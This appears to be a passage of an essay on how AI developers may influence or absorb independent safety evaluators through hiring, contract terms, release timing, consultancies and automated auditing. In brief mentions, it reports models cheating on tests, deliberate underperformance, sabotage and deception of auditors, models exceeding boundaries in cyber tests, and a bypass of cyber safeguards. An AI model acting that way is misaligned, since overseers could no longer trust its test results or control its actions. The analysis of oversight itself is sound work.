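A developer can get much of an evaluator's expertise by hiring its staff. METR would lose a fifth of its technical staff if five people left. If Anthropic hired three of the six METR employees who work inside Anthropic, METR would have to train replacements in the middle of an assessment. Employees who hope for such a job could also judge the developer more gently, even before it makes an offer.

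People also move from developers to outside groups. Miles Brundage left OpenAI before he founded AVERI. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that during the talks with Goodfire, Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher. Buying Goodfire would have brought Cammarata back to OpenAI.

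These two moves put people with inside knowledge into outside organizations, which can improve an audit. Two moves are too few to show whether outside groups gain or lose staff overall. To find out, someone would have to count departures in both directions and note how many people left for a company they had just assessed.

### Who writes the rules

A developer can control an evaluator's work by deciding what the evaluator can see and when, and what it can tell anyone else. This is harder to notice than buying the evaluator, because the evaluator keeps its name, staff and tests.

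OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers, who had to get written approval before publishing. OpenAI treated the outputs of its unreleased models, the testers' own work and the contract terms as confidential. It said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and pointed to reports by METR and Apollo that had come out after such reviews.

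Some terms helped the testers. OpenAI offered to pay all of them and never made payment depend on the result. Under one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ended after two years, except for trade secrets. Payment that doesn't depend on the result protects testers, but it doesn't help much if the developer can refuse to let them publish.

In its May 2026 guidance on methods, OpenAI asks evaluators to state whether they are measuring the most a model can do, comparing models under equal conditions, or testing safeguards. It also asks them to describe the tasks, the software around the model and the computing budget, and to explain how they checked for cheating, refusals, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance.

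Most of this is good advice, and it doesn't consistently make OpenAI look good. In one set of cyberattack tests, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have made the model look less dangerous. OpenAI also cites METR's test of GPT-5.4, in which removing successes obtained by cheating cut the estimated time horizon from about 13 hours to about 6. That adjustment made the model look less capable, and readers need to know about it to interpret the score.

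The advice on software is more debatable. OpenAI asks evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline test in Codex, its coding product, which makes sense for measuring what a customer or an attacker could do. But OpenAI also suggests Codex's open-source version as a shared harness for comparing different companies' models, which could give OpenAI's models an advantage.

Suppose two models would each complete 60% of the tasks with familiar tools, but unfamiliar tools cause one to fail 3% of the tasks it would otherwise complete. Its score would drop to 58.2%, which is enough to lose a close comparison. Anthropic's Claude-based scaffold caused errors of this kind for OpenAI's models in 2025. OpenAI offers a fairer alternative, a fixed set of standard harnesses that testers choose in advance.

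The guidance places far more requirements on evaluators than on developers. OpenAI's list of what future standards should require doesn't include disclosing who chose the question, who paid, or whether the developer could block publication. A report could meet every item on the list without telling readers that the developer had approved the text. Evaluators can still add such information. A month later, METR disclosed at the top of its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text.

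The guidance also leaves open how outsiders should test a model's tendency to misbehave, as opposed to its capabilities. Apollo and METR work on that question, and whoever writes the first accepted rules for these tests will have a lot of influence over future audits.

Some of the terms that favor developers appear in guidance from their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), which describes its member companies' practices. According to the Forum, outsiders can confirm a developer's own tests, apply different methods or provide expertise the developer lacks. But their assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal safety work, and developers decide when to bring outsiders in and how deep the assessments go, based on what the developers judge most useful.

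The Frontier Model Forum also recommends giving assessors only "the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data. A strict reading of that rule would have prevented Apollo from checking whether training gave a model an incentive to subvert its developer. The forum even accepts that sufficiently independent people inside the company could do some of the open-ended assessments. Such people can do the work well, but they are still the company's employees.

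The same guidance also includes points that favor evaluators. The forum lists independent judgment among the marks of an effective assessment, wants outsiders to be able to choose their own methods when testing a model's robustness, and acknowledges that assessors need sustainable funding. Evaluators can quote these points in negotiations, though the forum describes its members' practices and doesn't prescribe standards.

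A developer can also control the outcome by deciding when to release. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found a way around GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours of expert testing. OpenAI reported that it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The institute was independent and did competent work, but the public still had to rely on OpenAI's account of the fix.

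Safety incidents may give developers a legitimate reason to set tighter terms for outside evaluators. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had gone beyond the intended boundaries during cyber tests at two outside partners. A developer could reasonably respond by requiring partners to run such tests in an environment it controls. That might prevent another incident, but it would also give the company more control over the tools and records that evaluators use.

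Governments write some of the rules too. In July, the government network NAAIMES (2026) published a guide for outside evaluators that builds partly on work by NIST, the US standards agency. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI tries to influence such standards by recommending its own guidance to governments as a basis for them. Governments could use the technical parts of that guidance and add rules on publication and independence.

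The main evidence against a takeover by this route is that the terms have improved. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's assessments, and a month later OpenAI gave Apollo better terms on redactions and access to training data, a year after publishing its approval clauses. But both companies made these concessions after the incidents of summer 2026, when they needed to restore trust, and they could offer less once that need passes.

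### Consultancies and automated testing

A developer can displace an outside group by giving its work to another company instead of doing it in-house. Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, although Accenture also earns money from helping clients adopt Claude. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could bring in other large firms, because much of the work is checking records and internal controls against a written law.

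Standards make it easier for large consultancies to take over the work, because they can train staff to follow a detailed procedure more quickly than they can find people who know how to look for an unfamiliar flaw. AVERI and METR want clearer standards and wider use of their methods, so their success could help larger competitors. The public might still gain if audits became more common and the large firms did them honestly.

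So far, the consultancies have not taken over the deepest work. In October, METR was the only evaluator in Anthropic's highest tier of access, while Accenture's partnership was still at an early stage. The Frontier Model Forum said that people who combine deep technical knowledge of AI with expertise in fields such as biology are rare. Large firms can hire such people but must compete with developers for them. They may also hire small groups as subcontractors. It would then matter whether the specialists or the consultancy had the final say on the report.

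AI systems could replace some of the specialists' labor. In the 2025 joint exercise, each investigation by Anthropic's second agent took about half an hour. Running 50 investigations on each of six models would take about 150 hours one at a time, but many can run at once. A small team or a developer can therefore search far more conversations than its staff could conduct themselves.

Automation has been weakest at testing for strategic deception, which is Apollo's specialty. Anthropic wrote that its auditor agent often had difficulty carrying out the complicated scenarios meant to test for it, and that the judge often failed to track the consequences of the model's actions. Anthropic therefore published no scores for that part. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that its methods could catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly, which is easier than catching one that hides its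 sabotage. Auditing agents have probably improved since then, but METR and Redwood still found theirs unreliable when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in that summer.

If automated auditors become reliable, outside groups may lose most of the routine testing. Someone would still have to choose the auditor model, decide what counts as a failure and check that the model under test isn't deceiving the auditor. A developer that does all three itself can run many tests without any independent check on its conclusions.

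### Which work is hardest to take over

Developers leave safety work undone when it requires rivals' secrets, when nobody would trust their results, when the findings could hurt whoever pays, or when most of the benefit goes to others. The table shows how these reasons apply to each kind of outside work, and lists comparisons of public models separately from comparisons of companies' internal systems.

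| Work | Requires rivals' secrets? | Less credible from a developer? | Could hurt the developer if it pays? | Do others get most of the benefit? | Could a developer do the technical task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing public models | No | Somewhat, though others can repeat the tests | Yes | Partly | Yes, and some already do |
| Comparing internal systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Only if rivals agree |
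| Scorecards | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Promise tracking | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Claim audits | No, only its own | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, with an internal review |
| Embedded audits | No, only its own | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, since its staff already have access |

A developer could do nearly all of this work. It would have serious technical difficulty only in comparing internal systems, because rivals would have to open their records to a competitor. Whether outside organizations keep the rest of the work depends on whether people care who reached the conclusion.

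Developers already do much of the testing of public models themselves. It would be a good sign for outside organizations if Meridian published a Petri comparison in which Claude did badly and buyers took it more seriously than Anthropic's own results. If customers and governments were content with the tables in developers' system cards, outside comparisons would offer little more than a second opinion.

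METR's four-company report is the closest thing so far to a comparison of internal systems. A second round in which no company could secretly withdraw would suggest that outside organizations can keep doing this work. The Frontier Model Forum could instead collect the same information from its members and publish only an industry average. That would complete the technical work, but readers could not tell which company had the weakest monitoring.

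A developer could grade itself and its rivals in a scorecard, but few people would trust the grades. A lack of evidence is a greater danger to scorecards. Four of the nine companies in the 2026 AI Safety Index didn't answer its survey. If more companies stopped answering and published less, the graders would still be independent but would have little to judge. More detailed disclosures, including ones that lower a company's grade, would be a good sign for the future of scorecards.

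Promise trackers are cheap to run and need nobody's permission, so taking over their work would bring a developer little benefit. The work requires promises specific enough to check, so it would become less useful if companies kept replacing firm commitments with ones that depend on what competitors do. It would become more valuable if a court or regulator used an outsider's record to establish what a company had promised.

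Anthropic's response to METR's critical review of its public report in November will soon test whether a claim auditor can publish an unwelcome finding and keep the work. If Anthropic gives METR equal or better access for its next risk report, that will be some evidence that an auditor can. If Anthropic narrows METR's access without a good reason, other evaluators will probably notice. A change of auditor alone would be weaker evidence that criticism loses an auditor the work, since METR might lack the staff.

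Apollo's four months inside OpenAI should end around March 2027, and Transluce hopes to begin its second assessment early that year. Renewals alone would be weak evidence of durability, because a developer has good reason to invite back an evaluator that causes no trouble. A renewal after a critical public report would be much stronger evidence. If OpenAI moved its other evaluators toward arrangements like Goodfire's, where the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, the outsiders would still do the technical work, but the public would lose most of their independent judgment.
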